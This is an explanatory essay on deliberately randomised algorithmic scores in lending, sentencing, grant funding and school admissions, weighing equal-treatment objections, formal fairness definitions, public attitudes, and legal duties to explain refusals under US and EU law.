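# Randomised algorithmic scores: the objections to giving identical people different scores, and the variation that human decisions add

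## What a randomised score is, and two meanings of equal treatment

An automated score is a number that a statistical model computes from the data in a person's record. Banks use these scores to decide who gets a loan, employers to sort job applicants, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The score is usually deterministic, meaning that it depends only on the recorded data and one fixed model, so the same record always gets the same score. A randomised score deliberately adds chance, either to the number or to the decision based on it, so the same record can get different results.

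Some researchers have proposed deliberately adding chance to these decisions, and most institutions resist the idea. A lender that approves one applicant and refuses another with the same file seems to break the rule that like cases should be treated alike, and it will struggle to give the refused applicant a reason. But loan officers and judges already differ unintentionally over identical cases, and so do some automated systems. The dispute is therefore partly about chance itself and partly about whether institutions should acknowledge its role in their decisions.

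### From a record to a decision

Consumer lending shows the path clearly because bank supervisors have written it down. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) is a chapter of the manual that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), an American bank regulator, gives its examiners. The text dates from March 2007 and describes points-based scorecards, but newer models replace the scorecard without changing the steps around it.

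A credit score is based on a credit bureau's file on the person's payments, debts and kinds of credit, plus whatever the applicant wrote on the form. A modeller builds the scoring model from a sample of past cases, normally at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 applicants whom the lender turned away. The modeller looks for the characteristics that best separate good accounts from bad ones, such as, perhaps, time at the present address, and assigns points to each possible answer. The applicant's score is the sum of these points. FICO scores, the best-known American kind, run from 300 to 850 and rank consumers by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on payments in the next 24 months.

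A cut-off turns the score into a decision. Applicants at or above it get credit and those below it do not. Setting the cut-off is a business choice, in which the bank weighs the income from extra approvals against the extra losses. Some banks instead use a band of scores and have staff review everyone inside it. Staff can also override the score in either direction, though the FDIC wants them to do so with considerable caution, because frequent overrides defeat the purpose of a cut-off.

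Universities, employers and research funders follow much the same procedure, except that they have a limited number of places. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) describe the usual steps in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*. Several reviewers score each candidate, and the institution combines the scores into a ranked list and selects from the top until the budget runs out, so the cut-off depends on the budget. A bank can in principle lend to everyone who reaches 650, but a funder with twenty grants cannot fund a twenty-first proposal, however good it is.

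### Where chance can enter

Chance can enter this path at the number, the cut-off rule, the choice of model or the choice of reviewer.

In the simplest design, the institution computes the score as usual and adds a random amount drawn from a known distribution centred on zero. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) observe in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that predictions about people are usually deterministic functions of the record, but their mathematical account of prediction includes a noise term that allows for such random additions.

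An institution can also keep the score fixed and randomise the cut-off. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, draw a new cut-off for each decision. Their procedure divides the range of possible cut-offs into intervals, picks an interval using precomputed probabilities, picks a cut-off at random within it, and approves the applicant if the score reaches that cut-off. For a single applicant, this can be equivalent to adding noise to the score, since adding 7 points to a score has the same effect as lowering the cut-off by 7.

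Research funders use a cruder form of randomisation, the partial lottery. They fund proposals that score above an upper line, reject those below a lower line, and draw lots with equal odds among the rest. Goldberg and colleagues list the New Zealand Health Research Council and the Swiss National Science Foundation among the funders that do this. A small change in score can still sharply change a proposal's chances. In one of their illustrations, a single extra point from a reviewer lifts a proposal from no chance to one chance in three. They propose a weighted lottery instead, in which the chance of selection rises linearly with the score. In their example with four candidates and two places, the chances are 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%.

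Randomness can also enter through the choice of model. Several models can be about equally accurate overall but score the same person differently, which is called model multiplicity. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) gives a medical example in which equally good models put the same patient at low, medium or high risk, with treatment ranging accordingly from monitoring to intensive care. An institution with several such models could pick one at random for each person. *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2017) explores this design, which gives anyone on whom the models disagree some chance of either result.

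When a developer trains one model and keeps it, chance often affects the scores too, but only once, while the model is being built. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) point out in *Systemizing Multiplicity* that some choices in building a model are arbitrary, such as the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator during training. A different seed might have given an applicant a different score. But once the developer has fixed the model, identical records always get the same score, so the score is deterministic.

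When a person decides a case, the result may depend on which person it is. Human decision noise is unwanted variation in human judgements of the same case, between people or in one person over time. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman came across it among insurance underwriters. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, an interview with Nesterak, he explained that bias is the average error and noise is the scatter. If a bank gives each file to whichever loan officer is free, an applicant's result may depend on chance, even though the bank didn't design it that way. Some institutions randomise reviewers on purpose. Goldberg and colleagues report that computer science conferences build chance into the assignment of reviewers to papers so that an author and a friendly reviewer cannot count on being matched.

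### Why anyone would add chance

Advocates of deliberate randomisation have several aims, and the same design is not best for all of them. One aim is to divide opportunities fairly. When people with equal or nearly equal claims compete for too few places, a draw gives each of them a chance at one. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) takes this position in its title.

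Another reason to randomise is to learn. A lender does not see how the people it refused would have repaid. It also cannot easily separate a borrower's own risk from the score's performative effect, which is the effect of a prediction on the outcome it predicts. For example, a high risk score can raise the interest rate and so make default more likely. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that randomness in the predictions can make this effect measurable. A funder that cares about fair division would randomise only among close cases, whereas a lender that wants to learn may prefer to give some chance to people well below the cutoff.

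Randomness can also make a system harder to game. Applicants who know the exact cut-off can adjust their records to land just above it, which is harder to do when the cut-off moves. Another reason to use randomness is privacy. Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much an output can reveal about any one person's data, depends on randomness, so a system that provides it may return slightly different numbers for the same record.

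### Equal chances and equal outcomes

Suppose two people with identical files apply for a loan. Both score 640, and the cut-off is 650. The lender adds to each score a separate random amount from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. An applicant gets the loan if the random amount is at least +10, one standard deviation above the mean, which happens about 16% of the time. The probability that exactly one of them gets the loan is 2 × 0.16 × 0.84, or about 27%, because either applicant could be the one who succeeds. Both fail about 71% of the time, and both succeed about 2.5% of the time. Without the random amounts, the lender would refuse both every time.

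The same arithmetic for other scores shows how far the effect reaches.

| Score before noise | Decision without noise | Chance of approval with noise | Chance that two identical applicants get different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | Refuse | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 640 | Refuse | 16% | 27% |
| 649 | Refuse | 46% | 50% |
| 651 | Approve | 54% | 50% |
| 660 | Approve | 84% | 27% |
| 680 | Approve | 99.9% | 0.3% |

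Noise of this size hardly affects applicants 30 points from the cutoff, but it greatly changes the odds for those close to it. Applicants at 649 and 651, who would have been refused and approved without the noise, now have a 46% and a 54% chance of approval. An applicant at 660, who would have been approved, now has a 16% risk of refusal.

The applicants at 640 have equal chances. Economists call this ex ante equality, meaning that identical people face the same probabilities before the draw. The applicants often lack ex post equality, which requires that identical people receive the same result after the draw. In *What is the general Welfare?*, Manski (2025) argues that democracies usually keep to ex post equality. Americans with the same income, deductions and exemptions owe the same federal income tax, and nobody would accept a lottery over tax rates instead. But the United States also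 audits taxpayers at random, calls people at random for jury service, and has used lotteries for Green Cards and the Vietnam draft. Manski takes these as signs of some willingness to accept ex ante equality alone. These precedents apply only partly to scoring, because many people take a loan refusal as a judgement on them, and nobody takes a jury summons that way.

The two applicants can get different answers because each has a separate draw. If the lender instead drew one random amount each morning and added it to every score that day, both would still have a 16% chance, but they would always get the same answer if they applied on the same day. Repeated draws can also even out the results. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (Singh, Kempe and Joachims, 2021) considers two equally promising candidates for one job. A coin flip gives them equal chances but unequal outcomes. If the same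 two compete many times, with a new flip each time, each wins about half the time. Mortgage and first-job decisions are too rare in a person's life for the results to even out this way.

A deterministic score already gives identical people equal chances, which for the pair at 640 are both zero. So where an institution can treat both people alike, adding separate noise to their scores can give them different outcomes without making their chances any more equal. Any gain in fairness has to come from elsewhere, such as a smaller gap between the chances of applicants at 649 and 651. Individual fairness, the formal requirement that similar people face similar probabilities of each outcome, concerns gaps of that kind.

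When two people want the same single place, no rule can give it to both, and *Breaking Ties among Equals* (2024) notes that equal treatment of equals is then unattainable without chance. *Smart Lotteries in School Choice* (Aziz, Biró and colleagues, 2026) explains that schools typically rank pupils only coarsely, by whether they live nearby or have a sibling at the school, and then break ties by lottery. High schools in Amsterdam use no priorities, only a single lottery.

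Economists who study school lotteries define "equal treatment of equals" in terms of probabilities. In *A Simple Method for School Choice Lotteries*, Okumura (2026) counts pupils as equals when they have the same preferences over schools and the same priority at every school, and requires only that they face the same probability distribution over schools. His method starts from an ordinary allocation, pools the seats that a group of equals received, and redistributes them at random within the group. If two such pupils held one seat at a popular school and one at an unpopular school, each would then have a 50% chance of getting either seat. Some of the disagreement about randomised scores is verbal, because one side takes "equal treatment" to mean equal probabilities and the other takes it to mean equal results.

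The disagreement is partly about substance, and *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair-Share Allocations* (2021) gives an example that shows where. If two people want one item, drawing lots is better than simply handing it to one of them. If there are two items, a lottery in which the winner takes both also gives equal chances, but the result is unfair, since each person could have had one. The two loan applicants at 640 look more like the second pair, because an ordinary bank could lend to both or to neither. A bank with money for only one more loan is like the school with one seat, and it can give the two applicants the same answer only by refusing them both.

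## The case that identical people must get identical scores

A bank that could lend to both applicants with a score of 640, or to neither, doesn't need to treat them differently. If it chooses between them at random, the refused applicant can fairly ask why, and opponents of randomised scores think the bank has no good answer.

### Like cases alike

This complaint goes back at least to Aristotle, who in the *Nicomachean Ethics* traced quarrels to equals receiving unequal shares and unequals receiving equal ones. In the *Politics* he argued that the best flutes should go to the best players, whatever their birth or looks, because only skill at playing is relevant. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart put the same idea at the centre of justice in *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he wrote that officials apply a law justly when they apply the same general rule to everyone without prejudice,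 self-interest or caprice. A random draw involves no prejudice or self-interest, but it can be called capricious because it separates two people on grounds that have nothing to do with either of them.

Under a fixed cut-off, a lender can tell a refused applicant that late payments pulled her score down to 640 and that the cut-off is 650. She may think the cut-off is in the wrong place, but she can see what would have changed the result, and she knows that the same cut-off applied to everyone else with her record. After a random draw, she may learn that a man with exactly the same late payments got the loan. The lender can explain why she had a 16% chance, but not why she lost and he won, because their files are identical. Lenders that must by law give reasons for a refusal also have a practical problem, but the moral complaint doesn't depend on any statute.

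A high-stakes score is also a judgement of a person, such as that they are likely to repay a loan or commit another crime. Suppose a court's risk tool adds noise, and two defendants with the same record are scored as medium risk and high risk. The judge releases the first and detains the second. The two men were not competing for anything, and the judge could have released both. The detained man has lost his liberty, and his file describes him as more dangerous than the other man, which nobody has any reason to believe. The court could keep the file accurate by randomising only the decision and not the score. But then the man would know that he was in jail because of a random draw.

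The same argument counts against fixed cut-offs. Applicants who score 649 and 651 are nearly alike, but a cut-off at 650 always gives them opposite results. Anyone who relies on the principle therefore has to explain why exact likeness matters so much more than near-likeness.

### Westen's objection and the replies

In 1982 the American law professor Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* that the principle of treating like people alike has no content of its own. "Like" has to mean alike in the respects that matter for the treatment, because no two people are alike in every respect and any two are alike in some. To know which respects matter, we need a rule about who should get the treatment, and we can apply that rule to each person without comparing them to anyone else. If the rule is that applicants who score 650 or above get a loan, an applicant with 660 should get one because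 of her score, whether or not another applicant with 660 got one.

Hart had already conceded part of this when he said the principle remains an empty form until someone settles which resemblances and differences are relevant. Aristotle had noticed the same problem, writing that everyone agrees shares should follow merit, but that democrats, oligarchs and aristocrats disagree about what merit is.

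The objection seriously weakens the case for identical scores. Two applicants with identical files are alike only in what the bank has recorded. One may be about to lose her job, and one may repay while the other defaults. A defender of randomisation can also propose a rule that gives everyone who scores 640 a 16% chance of a loan, so that any two applicants at 640 are treated the same. On Westen's analysis, we cannot use the principle to decide whether this rule is better or worse than a cut-off at 650. To reject the draw, an opponent must also assume that people are owed the same result, not just the same chance of one.

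Other law professors answered Westen within about a year. Erwin Chemerinsky's *In Defense of Equality* argued that the principle makes us care how people fare relative to one another, which a rule applied to one person at a time leaves out. He added that the principle creates a presumption in favour of the same treatment, so anyone who wants to treat people differently has to justify it. Kent Greenawalt's *How Empty Is the Idea of Equality?* held that the principle can have force of its own, even where nobody had a prior right to a particular treatment.

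Greenawalt's point applies well to lending. A bank owes nobody a loan, so if it refuses both applicants at 640, neither has much to complain about. If it lends to one, the other can complain that she was treated worse than someone with the same score. This seems to answer Westen, and it favours the opponents of randomisation. But a presumption of equal treatment can be rebutted. It entitles the refused applicant to hear what the draw achieves that treating both people alike would not.

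### The formal version of the principle permits chance

Computer scientists have given the principle a precise form. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start with a measure of distance between people, which fixes how similar any two of them are for the task at hand. They then treat a decision procedure as something that assigns each person a probability of each outcome. The procedure is individually fair if, for every pair of people x and y,

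D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here d(x, y) is the distance between the two people, M(x) and M(y) are their probabilities of the possible outcomes, and D measures how far apart those probabilities are. For a yes-or-no decision, the simplest D is the difference between the two people's chances of a yes, and that difference may not exceed the distance between them.

Suppose a regulator applies the rule to the lender from the previous section, which uses a cut-off of 650 and random amounts with a standard deviation of 10. The regulator decides that each point of difference in score justifies a difference of at most 4 percentage points in the chance of a loan.

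| Scores of the two applicants | Largest gap allowed | Gap with a fixed cut-off | Gap with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 and 640 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 649 and 651 | 8 | 100 | 8 |
| 640 and 660 | 80 | 100 | 68 |
| 620 and 680 | 100 | 100 | 99.7 |

The fixed cut-off breaks the rule for the pair at 649 and 651, whose chances of approval are 0% and 100%. Moving the cut-off doesn't help. If there are applicants at every score from 620 to 680, a procedure without chance can satisfy the rule only by giving neighbours the same answer, so it must approve all of them or none. The noisy procedure satisfies the rule for every pair, because the chance of approval never rises by more than 4 percentage points per point of score.

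Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, prove a more general limit. Even if an institution picks at random from a finite list of fixed yes-or-no rules, some very similar people will have chances of a yes that differ by at least one divided by the number of rules. With 100 rules, the gap is at least one percentage point.

The formal version of "treat like cases alike" permits chance, and practically requires it near a cut-off. But it doesn't defeat the refused applicant's complaint. The distance between two people who both score 640 is zero, so the rule requires that they have equal chances, but not equal outcomes. Someone who cares about outcomes can accept the rule and still object to the draw.

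Dwork and colleagues also note that giving everybody the same probabilities always satisfies the rule, so a lender that ignored the scores and approved each applicant with a 30% chance would pass. Because the rule does not require accuracy, they make accuracy a separate goal and look for the procedure with the smallest loss among those that satisfy the rule.

The result then depends on the distances, so Westen's objection applies here too. If the regulator let the chance of refusal differ by only 1 percentage point per point of score, the lender would need noise with a standard deviation of about 40, and an applicant at 690 would face a 16% risk of refusal. If the regulator declared 649 and 651 to be as different as two people can be, the fixed cut-off would pass for that pair. Dwork and colleagues want the distances to be public and open to revision, and they expect a regulator to impose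 them or a civil rights organisation to propose them. They admit that justifying access to such a measure is one of the most challenging parts of their framework.

Later work has tried to reduce that burden. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) examines what it means to be similar and points to a proposal that relies on a human arbiter. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) proposes a weaker requirement, that similar subpopulations get similar treatment, which needs only a small random sample of the distances between people. Under both approaches, somebody still has to make the moral judgement of which people are alike.

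### Coin flips between two thresholds

Chance has also been used in scoring to promote fairness between groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed a standard called equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). In lending, it means that people who would repay have the same chance of approval whatever their group, and the same holds among people who would default.

A single cut-off per group often cannot give the groups equal approval rates among both good payers and defaulters. Raising a group's cut-off lowers both of its rates. If the score predicts repayment better in one group than in another, there may be no pair of cut-offs that matches both rates, apart from approving everyone or no one. Hardt and colleagues solve this with two thresholds. Applicants above the upper threshold get the loan, those below the lower one don't, and those in between get it at random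 with a set probability.

In an invented example, a cut-off score of 650 approves 75% of good payers and 25% of defaulters in group B. The score predicts repayment better in group A.

| Rule for group A | Good payers approved | Defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 600 | 90% | 40% |
| Cut-off at 650 | 80% | 25% |
| Cut-off at 700 | 60% | 10% |
| Fair coin between 600 and 700 | 75% | 25% |

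With the coin, the lender approves the 60% of good payers above 700 and half of the 30% between the thresholds, or 75% in total. It also approves 10% of defaulters plus half of another 30%, or 25% in total. Both of group A's approval rates now match group B's.

Hardt and colleagues also describe a weaker standard, equal opportunity, which covers only the people who would repay. A lender can meet it without randomising, by setting a separate fixed cut-off for each group. The lender in the example could approve 75% of group A's good payers by setting that group's cut-off a little above 650.

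Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, show that a procedure without randomness can reach equalised odds only under restrictive conditions on the data, while a randomised one can nearly always reach it. In one of their simulations, the fixed and randomised classifiers had similar accuracy (55% and 54%), but the remaining gap between the groups' error rates was 0.34 for the fixed classifier and 0.03 for the randomised one. Both were much less accurate than a model with no fairness constraint, which was right 71% of the time.

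### The objections to the coin

The example for group A shows the main objection. A fixed cut-off at 650 would have approved 80% of the group's good payers and the same 25% of its defaulters. The coin denies loans to five more in every hundred good payers, and nobody in group B gains. Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018) make the general point in *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* that randomising changes nothing for the group with the higher error rate and leaves the other group worse off, so no group would choose it. The lender also ignores information it holds, because it tosses the same coin for applicants at 690 and 610 even though it knows the first is a better risk.

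Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, found the same problem in real American credit scores, using the data on which Hardt and colleagues had tested their method. Randomisation had replaced one sharp cutoff with two. White applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both had a 50% chance of a loan, although the lower scorers were 6.6 times as likely to default. Those with a score of 24.5 had no chance, although they were only 1.03 times as likely to default as those with a score of 25.

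The odds also differed by race. Black applicants between their own thresholds had a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant between thresholds had, and no black applicant faced the 50% chance. Small and colleagues treat people of different races as too dissimilar for individual fairness to compare, but many people would dispute that. The old principle brings to mind cases like this, where two applicants have the same score but different chances because of race.

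Within a group, people also lose out at random, without regard to merit. Noriega-Campero and colleagues object that randomisation harms the unlucky rather than the people about whom the model is least certain. The objection is strongest when an institution has only a yes or no from its model and reverses some of those answers at random. With two thresholds, only people whose scores fall between them face a random decision, so clear cases are unaffected.

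Finally, applicants may try again. Tang and Zhang describe a bank client between the thresholds who asks the bank to rerun the model until it approves him. If each attempt has a 50% chance of approval, he has a 94% chance of being approved within four attempts. If everyone did this, the lower threshold alone would decide who was approved, and the equalised odds would disappear. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta's *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* gives the example of a spam filter that catches a message 99% of the time. If the filter makes a new random draw for each copy, a spammer who sends 300 copies has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

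### Answers to the objections

Hardt and colleagues defend equalised odds partly by its effect on the lender. Under this standard, the lender can do no better for any group than it does for the group it predicts worst, so it has a reason to find better data on that group. Under a single cut-off, the group itself is harmed by the poor predictions. This answers the complaint that no group gains, but only if the lender responds. If better data are unavailable or too expensive, group A's good payers lose loans without any group gaining.

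Small and colleagues still use chance, but they avoid sudden jumps in probability by replacing the flat band with a curve along which the probability rises steadily with the score. In the credit data, a white applicant at 49.5 was then between 2.6 and 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as one at 25, depending on the curve. Accuracy barely changed (82.42% with the flat band and 82.43% to 82.44% with the curves). For white applicants, the gentlest curve never raised the chance by more than about 3 percentage points per point of score. For black applicants, whose band gave very high odds, the steepest curve raised it by up to about 42. Because a smooth curve can still be steep, people with similar scores can still have quite different chances.

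Noriega-Campero and colleagues propose collecting more information instead of randomising. They compare a fair lender to a hospital, which orders more tests for a patient whose diagnosis is unclear. In their method, the institution keeps asking for facts about a person until the predicted probability is high or low enough to decide, or until there is nothing left to ask. They tried it on four public datasets, including a Mexican survey of 70,305 households in which the task was to identify the poor. For the same average amount of information per person, both population groups had lower error rates than under randomisation.

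Collecting more information is the best answer to the charge of waste, and where an institution can reasonably do so, it should probably prefer this to a random draw. However, Noriega-Campero and colleagues assume that every fact costs the same to collect, and they leave the burden on applicants, including the loss of privacy, to later work. People with the least information on file would face the most questions, and some cases would still be too close to call after every question had been asked.

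Another answer is to design a randomised procedure and then remove the randomness, which computer scientists call derandomising. Cotter and colleagues compared several ways of doing this. An institution can approve everyone whose probability of approval is above one half, but if every applicant had a 51% chance, it would approve all of them instead of about 51%. Or it can use a hash function, which turns each record into a number that looks random but is always the same for that record, and approve the applicant if the number falls below her probability. This keeps overall approval rates close to the intended ones, and an applicant who reapplies with the same record gets the same decision.

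Hashing gives identical records identical results, which meets the literal demand for identical scores but does little for its spirit. Wu and colleagues prove that hashing can be almost as unfair to similar people as possible. Two applicants with 46% and 54% chances of approval would get different answers about half the time, just as they would with separate random draws. The refused applicant would also get a strange explanation, because a trivial change to her record might have produced a different number and a loan. Cotter and colleagues warn that a spammer can beat a hashing filter in this way, by sending copies of a message that differ only in their spacing.

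Wu and colleagues also examine a simpler method that uses one random threshold for everyone, like the single daily draw in the previous section. The applicants at 46% and 54% then get different answers only if the threshold falls between them, which happens 8% of the time. They prove that no method preserves individual fairness better, but the totals can vary widely. If a thousand applicants each have a 50% chance, a single threshold approves all of them or none, which would not work for a funder with twenty grants. They therefore also offer a compromise, in which similar people usually share a threshold and dissimilar people do not. It keeps the totals close to their targets but loosens the limit on gaps from one point of probability per point of distance to about one and a half.

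Drawing one random threshold for all applicants meets much of the moral objection while still using chance, because identical applicants always get the same result. But once drawn, the threshold is an ordinary cut-off, and the people just below it are in the same position as the applicant at 649. A lender can solve the separate problem of repeated applications more simply, by recording the first draw and reusing it until the applicant's circumstances change.

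### What people think of chance

Philosophers who defend lotteries usually assume that people can come to see them as fair. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this assumption on the American public. It asked what an institution should do under model multiplicity, when two equally good models disagree about a person.

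They first had 199 people rate 18 situations by how much was at stake and how uncertain the right answer was, then chose eight that covered the range. These were access to a preventative care plan, job probation, tumour detection, tax audits, airline seat upgrades, rebooking on overfull flights, early access to a shopping app, and the removal of fake reviews. In the main survey, 358 adults in the United States each considered one of the eight. After a short lesson on multiplicity and a comprehension check, each person made eight choices between pairs of methods, some of which had a small drawback, such as an extra $5 on a ticket or a longer wait for the doctor.

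| Method when the two models disagree | How often respondents chose it when it was on offer |
|---|---|
| Let a human expert decide | 79.5% |
| Train a more complex model | about 60% |
| Give the person the better outcome | about 58% |
| Keep using the original model | about 42% |
| Give the person the worse outcome | about 33% |
| Choose at random | 27.9% |

If respondents had been indifferent, each method would have scored 50%. Random choice came last, although the gap between it and always giving the worse outcome was too small to be statistically reliable. Respondents also clearly preferred keeping the original model to choosing at random. This is surprising, because an arbitrary model and a coin flip are much the same for a person who meets the system once. Meyer and colleagues suggest that people may imagine dealing with the system repeatedly, or may value a fixed model because it seems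 predictable and accountable.

Before seeing the list, respondents had written down their own solutions. Of the 358, 244 mentioned a human expert and 10 mentioned chance. Five of those ten concerned flight upgrades and two concerned tax audits. Respondents tolerated chance somewhat more when little was at stake and when the decision gave a benefit. Tax audits were the exception among the high-stakes cases. Meyer and colleagues suspect that people see audits as impersonal and already half random, but expect a doctor or a manager to know them and to explain a decision. If so, the public shares the intuition that a random draw is a bad way to set a score that judges a person.

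The survey is weaker evidence against using chance than it appears from its headline numbers. The descriptions told respondents that the institution had checked its model against human experts, which made the experts the standard of correctness. They did not mention how often experts disagree with one another. The final eight situations left out lending, hiring and university admissions, which were among the original 18. Respondents were also choosing for imaginary people, and Meyer and colleagues caution that people can behave differently in real settings. The study does not establish why people disliked chance, or whether a fuller explanation would have changed their minds.

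People who have taken part in a real lottery are more favourable. In 2020 Mengyao Liu and colleagues published a survey of researchers who had applied for Explorer Grants, which the Health Research Council of New Zealand allocates by partial lottery. Of the 126 who replied, 63% thought the lottery acceptable for these grants and 25% did not. For other kinds of grant, 40% were in favour and 37% against. Winners were more supportive than losers, and only 39% of the researchers invited had replied, so the true level of support may be lower. Several respondents supported the lottery only if the council first removed ineligible proposals and funded outstanding ones, so that the draw covered only proposals of equal merit.

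In experiments reported in *Decisions by Coin Toss* in 2010, the psychologists Gideon Keren and Karl Halvor Teigen found that people often rejected a coin toss even when they agreed that no argument favoured either option. They disliked it most in matters of life and death, including cases where they thought both people deserved the same chance of rescue. An actual coin bothered them more than the abstract idea of a random device, and they were more willing to accept random choice as a guard against favouritism.

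In *Fair Procedures* (2005), Gary Bolton, Jordi Brandts and Axel Ockenfels found that players in economic games who could not have an even split accepted an unbiased draw about as readily as they would have accepted the split. This result applies much better to the one-seat case, where only one person can get what they want, than to a bank that could have lent to both.

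## The case from reasons, repeatability and law

A bank that refuses a loan may have to defend the refusal to the applicant, a bank examiner and, perhaps years later, a judge. A deterministic score makes this easy in principle, because the bank can run the applicant's saved record through the saved model and get the original score. If the model adds a fresh random amount each time, the bank gets a different score and cannot show how it reached its decision.

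But a lender can give two identical applicants with scores of 640 different answers and still reproduce each decision exactly if it stores the random amount it added to each score. Storage costs almost nothing, so the objection about repeatability applies mainly to randomness that nobody recorded. The rules vary on whether an applicant, an examiner or a judge has to accept the stored number as an explanation.

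### Reasons for refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to explain refusals. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant, who is then entitled to the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. Telling her only that she missed the qualifying score or failed the lender's internal standards does not satisfy the regulation.

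The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, explains these duties in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons a lender gives must describe the factors "actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender need not explain how a factor counted, so it can simply state "length of residence". It must name the real factor even when that factor's connection with repayment is unclear, such as the age of the applicant's car.

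The commentary does not mention chance. Suppose the lender from the earlier sections, which uses a cut-off of 650 and random amounts with a standard deviation of 10, has to write to three refused applicants.

| Score before noise | Random amount | Final score | Result without noise | Accurate main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | −4 | 636 | Refuse | Her record |
| 640 | +6 | 646 | Refuse | Her record |
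| 660 | −14 | 646 | Approve | The random amount |

The usual letter about late payments is still accurate for the two applicants at 640. It would mislead the applicant at 660, because 84% of people with her record get the loan. The random amount was the principal reason for her refusal, so the lender apparently has to disclose it.

One method the CFPB accepts for choosing reasons would hide this. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the minimum, and reports the factors on which she fell furthest below it. The applicant at 660 has a higher total than that group, but she will probably be below its average on something. The method would then produce an ordinary-looking reason that had little to do with the refusal.

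It is unclear whether Regulation B lets a lender give a lost random draw as the reason for a refusal. If an application goes through a score and then a loan officer's review, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed, which suggests that a lender should tell an applicant who lost a draw that this was the reason. But the reasons for a refusal based on a scoring system must relate only to factors scored in the system, and a random number may not count as one. Regulation B doesn't forbid random refusals, but it makes them legally risky and awkward to explain. A lender can avoid most of the problem by using chance only to approve applicants. If it approves everyone above the cut-off and a random few below it, every applicant it refuses will have a record that put her below the cut-off.

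The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect people. It also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice has applied these rules to credit scores twice. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, a refused borrower had asked Germany's main credit bureau about a score, but the bureau kept the weights secret. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. It said that providing a complex formula would not be enough, but that explaining how far different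 data would have changed the result might be.

Neither ruling concerned chance. A lottery is easier to explain than most statistical models, since anyone can understand "we added a random number". But the explanation that the court suggested becomes harder to give, because the applicant at 660 could have got the loan with exactly the same data. The lender would have to give probabilities, for instance by telling an applicant at 640 that 20 more points would have raised her chance of a loan from 16% to 84%. In *SCHUFA* the court also stressed that companies should use appropriate statistical procedures and minimise errors, so a lender would need a good reason to add noise that makes its predictions worse.

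The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions. The right has applied since August 2026, but the article that defines which systems are high-risk does not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear how far applicants can use the right before then.

The reasons for a decision may be inadequate under a deterministic score too. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, describe a "crisis in justifiability". A lender can list the factors that lowered an applicant's score, but it has no good answer if she asks why it didn't use an equally accurate model that would have approved her. They mention the legal scholar Pauline Kim's reply that nobody is entitled to have one equally accurate model chosen over another. That argument also helps defend a lender that picks between such models at random.

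Black and colleagues distinguish arbitrary selection, in which nobody considered the choice, from random selection, in which somebody deliberately left it to chance. They agree with the legal scholars Perry and Zarsky that a decision to use chance must be reasoned. In practice, this puts a heavier burden on lenders that are open about using chance. They have to justify the draw, while a lender whose random seed happened to produce a harsh model is rarely asked about the seed.

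### Appeal and audit

An appeal usually begins with a mistake, such as a payment that the credit bureau wrongly marked as late. Under a deterministic score, the bank corrects the record and runs the model again, and any change in the result comes from the correction. A bank that adds noise should keep the original random amount, because with a new draw nobody could tell whether the correction or the draw had changed the result. But suppose the correction raises an applicant's score from 640 to 655 and her stored random amount is −8. Her final score is 647, so the bank refuses her again, and an appeals officer will find it hard to defend that decision when the bank would normally approve a score of 655.

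Deterministic scores don't guarantee useful appeals either. Ganesh and colleagues note that a lender's advice on how to overturn a refusal can become invalid when the lender replaces its model. An applicant may spend a year paying down a credit card because the old model weighted the balance heavily, then find that the new model doesn't weight it heavily.

The Houston teachers' case of 2017 shows what a court may require when people cannot check their scores. The school district rated teachers with software that estimated how much each had added to pupils' progress in tests, and it wanted to dismiss those with low ratings. The software's vendor kept its formulas secret, and the district did not verify the results. A teacher who found an error could not get it corrected promptly, because the district would have had to pay to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might have changed other teachers'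 scores.

The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* a federal magistrate judge, Stephen Smith, allowed its main claim to go to trial. He held that the teachers had no meaningful way to ensure that the scores their jobs depended on were correct. He rejected a separate claim that it was irrational to use the scores at all, because the constitution lets governments use blunt tools. The case settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

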